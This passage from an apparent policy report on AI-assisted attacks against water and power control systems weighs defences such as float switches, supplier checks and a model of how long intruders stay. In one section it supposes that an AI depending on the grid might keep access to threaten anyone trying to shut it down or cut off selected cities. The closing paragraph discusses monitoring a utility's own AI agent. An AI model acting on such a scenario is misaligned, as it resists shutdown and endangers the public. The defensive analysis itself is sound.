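Early attacks may also push owners to act. The number of exposed Rockwell controllers in the United States fell by 24 per cent in the months after the April 2026 warning, and several of the programmes above followed that summer's attacks on water systems. However, attacks take up the time of the specialists whom owners need for hardening. Miller quotes a Reuters survey of 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms, most of which reported 30 to 100 per cent more breaches in October than a year earlier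 or than in the rest of 2026.

Defenders don't have to outpace attackers if they run plants by hand or design them so that an attack can do only limited damage. *Why Protecting Critical Infrastructure Security Requires a Military Mindset* (Cleveland, 2026) argues that owners should assume intruders will get in and prepare for the disruption. Idaho National Laboratory argues that functions that must not fail should not depend on continually outdoing attackers who use AI, and that redesign is becoming cheaper relative to adding more monitoring. At our pumping station, a mechanical float switch could cut the pump's power at 5.5 metres. An attacker who changed the set point to 9 metres could then not overflow the tank, however capable their software was.

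The float switch does not keep the pump running, so an attacker could still stop the pump and let the tank empty. Preventing that takes a crew to run the pump by hand, and few respondents to the 2026 SANS survey were sure they could operate manually for more than two days. Redesign also takes money and outages, although one switch costs far less than a new controller.

The most ambitious hope is that AI will make software far safer. Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview to let developers catch flaws before they release a product, and the Firefox result makes this plausible. Plants would benefit slowly. If controllers last 20 years, half of those in service ten years from now would still be old ones, even if every controller sold from now on were free of flaws. Better code would also not help where a controller is insecure by design.

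### Reasons for pessimism

The pessimists' strongest argument is that owners replace controllers slowly, a problem that better software does not solve. Owners can partly make up for this by replacing the most dangerous controllers first and protecting the others with firewalls and float switches.

The large number of small owners is a second obstacle. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) considers how AI affects the balance between attackers and the organisations slowest to adopt new defences. It cites a 2017 study in which turning a flaw into an exploit took about three weeks on average, and treats this as a sign that skill is scarce. If AI supplies that skill, small waterworks will no longer be protected by their obscurity.

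However, small owners share suppliers, as in the water HMI case, where one manufacturer helped its customers with the repairs. A supplier with good AI tools could check every customer's set-up, which would do more than sending the tools to thousands of towns. But if the supplier lets an AI agent log in to all its customers' systems, an attacker who took over the agent's account could reach them all.

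Intruders who are already inside a network are harder to counter. Lee (2026) warns in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* that adversaries already operate inside industrial networks and that owners need to monitor those networks before they add AI. Lee runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring, but Volt Typhoon's five years in American networks support his warning. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) also find in *Load-Bearing* that US infrastructure is adopting AI faster than owners can guard against the risks.

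The hopeful reply is that AI intruders are easy to spot for now. Miller cites one case, described by Google, in which an AI agent tested 27 permissions in 23 seconds, and another in which an agent's repeated failures left 240 entries in a log. Britain's NCSC expects such tools to become stealthier. Monitoring installed now should therefore catch more than the same monitoring installed in two years.

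### An AI that depends on the infrastructure

This section has so far assumed an attacker who gains from damage, or at least does not suffer from it. That might not hold for an AI acting on its own account, because it runs on chips that need electricity and usually cooling, so a long national blackout could stop it too. Such an AI would have a reason to avoid wrecking the grid if it wanted to keep running and had no power supply of its own.

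An AI that depends on the grid could still do harm. It might prefer lasting access to a grid over causing a blackout, so that it could threaten anyone who tried to shut it down or keep power flowing to the data centres it uses. It could also do selective damage, such as cutting off a city that has no data centres. It would lose its reason for restraint if it gained control of its own power plants and chip supply. That reason would not restrain an AI that did not care whether it kept running, or one that misjudged the effects of its actions.

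An intruder that, like Volt Typhoon, would rather keep its access than cause damage does not carry out the early attacks that optimists expect to spur owners into action. The window of exposure also matters less once the intruder is inside, because patching the VPN does not remove someone who has already copied the administrators' passwords or created an account.

A simple model shows how much eviction matters. Suppose that an intruder stays for an average time *D* before staff remove it, and that a new one gets in after an average gap *G*. The share of time with an intruder inside is

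D / (D + G)

If intruders stay 300 days, about as long as Volt Typhoon had access in Littleton, and the next intrusion begins five years after they leave, someone is inside 14 per cent of the time. Doubling that gap to ten years through better patching and logins would reduce the share to 7.6 per cent, as would halving the stay to 150 days. If intruders stay five years and the gap is also five years, someone is inside 50 per cent of the time, and removing them within 30 days would reduce that to 1.6 per cent.

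Removing intruders sooner would do little against an attacker who strikes within an hour of entry, so patching and disconnection matter more in that case. Removing a patient attacker is at least as valuable as keeping one out, but it takes different work. Staff have to change every password at once, since an intruder who notices a partial clean-up can come back through an account they missed. They also have to compare the program in each controller with a saved copy and rebuild the engineering workstations from clean sources. AI tools could quickly do much of the comparison, but reloading a controller's program may require an outage.

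The utility's own AI tools need the same scrutiny, because commands from an agent with a maintenance login look like ordinary work. A second AI is less useful as a monitor if it is a copy of the same model, because the two are likely to share faults. The utility could remove the agent if it kept separate records that neither AI could alter and had a person who could withdraw the agent's login without stopping the pumps.
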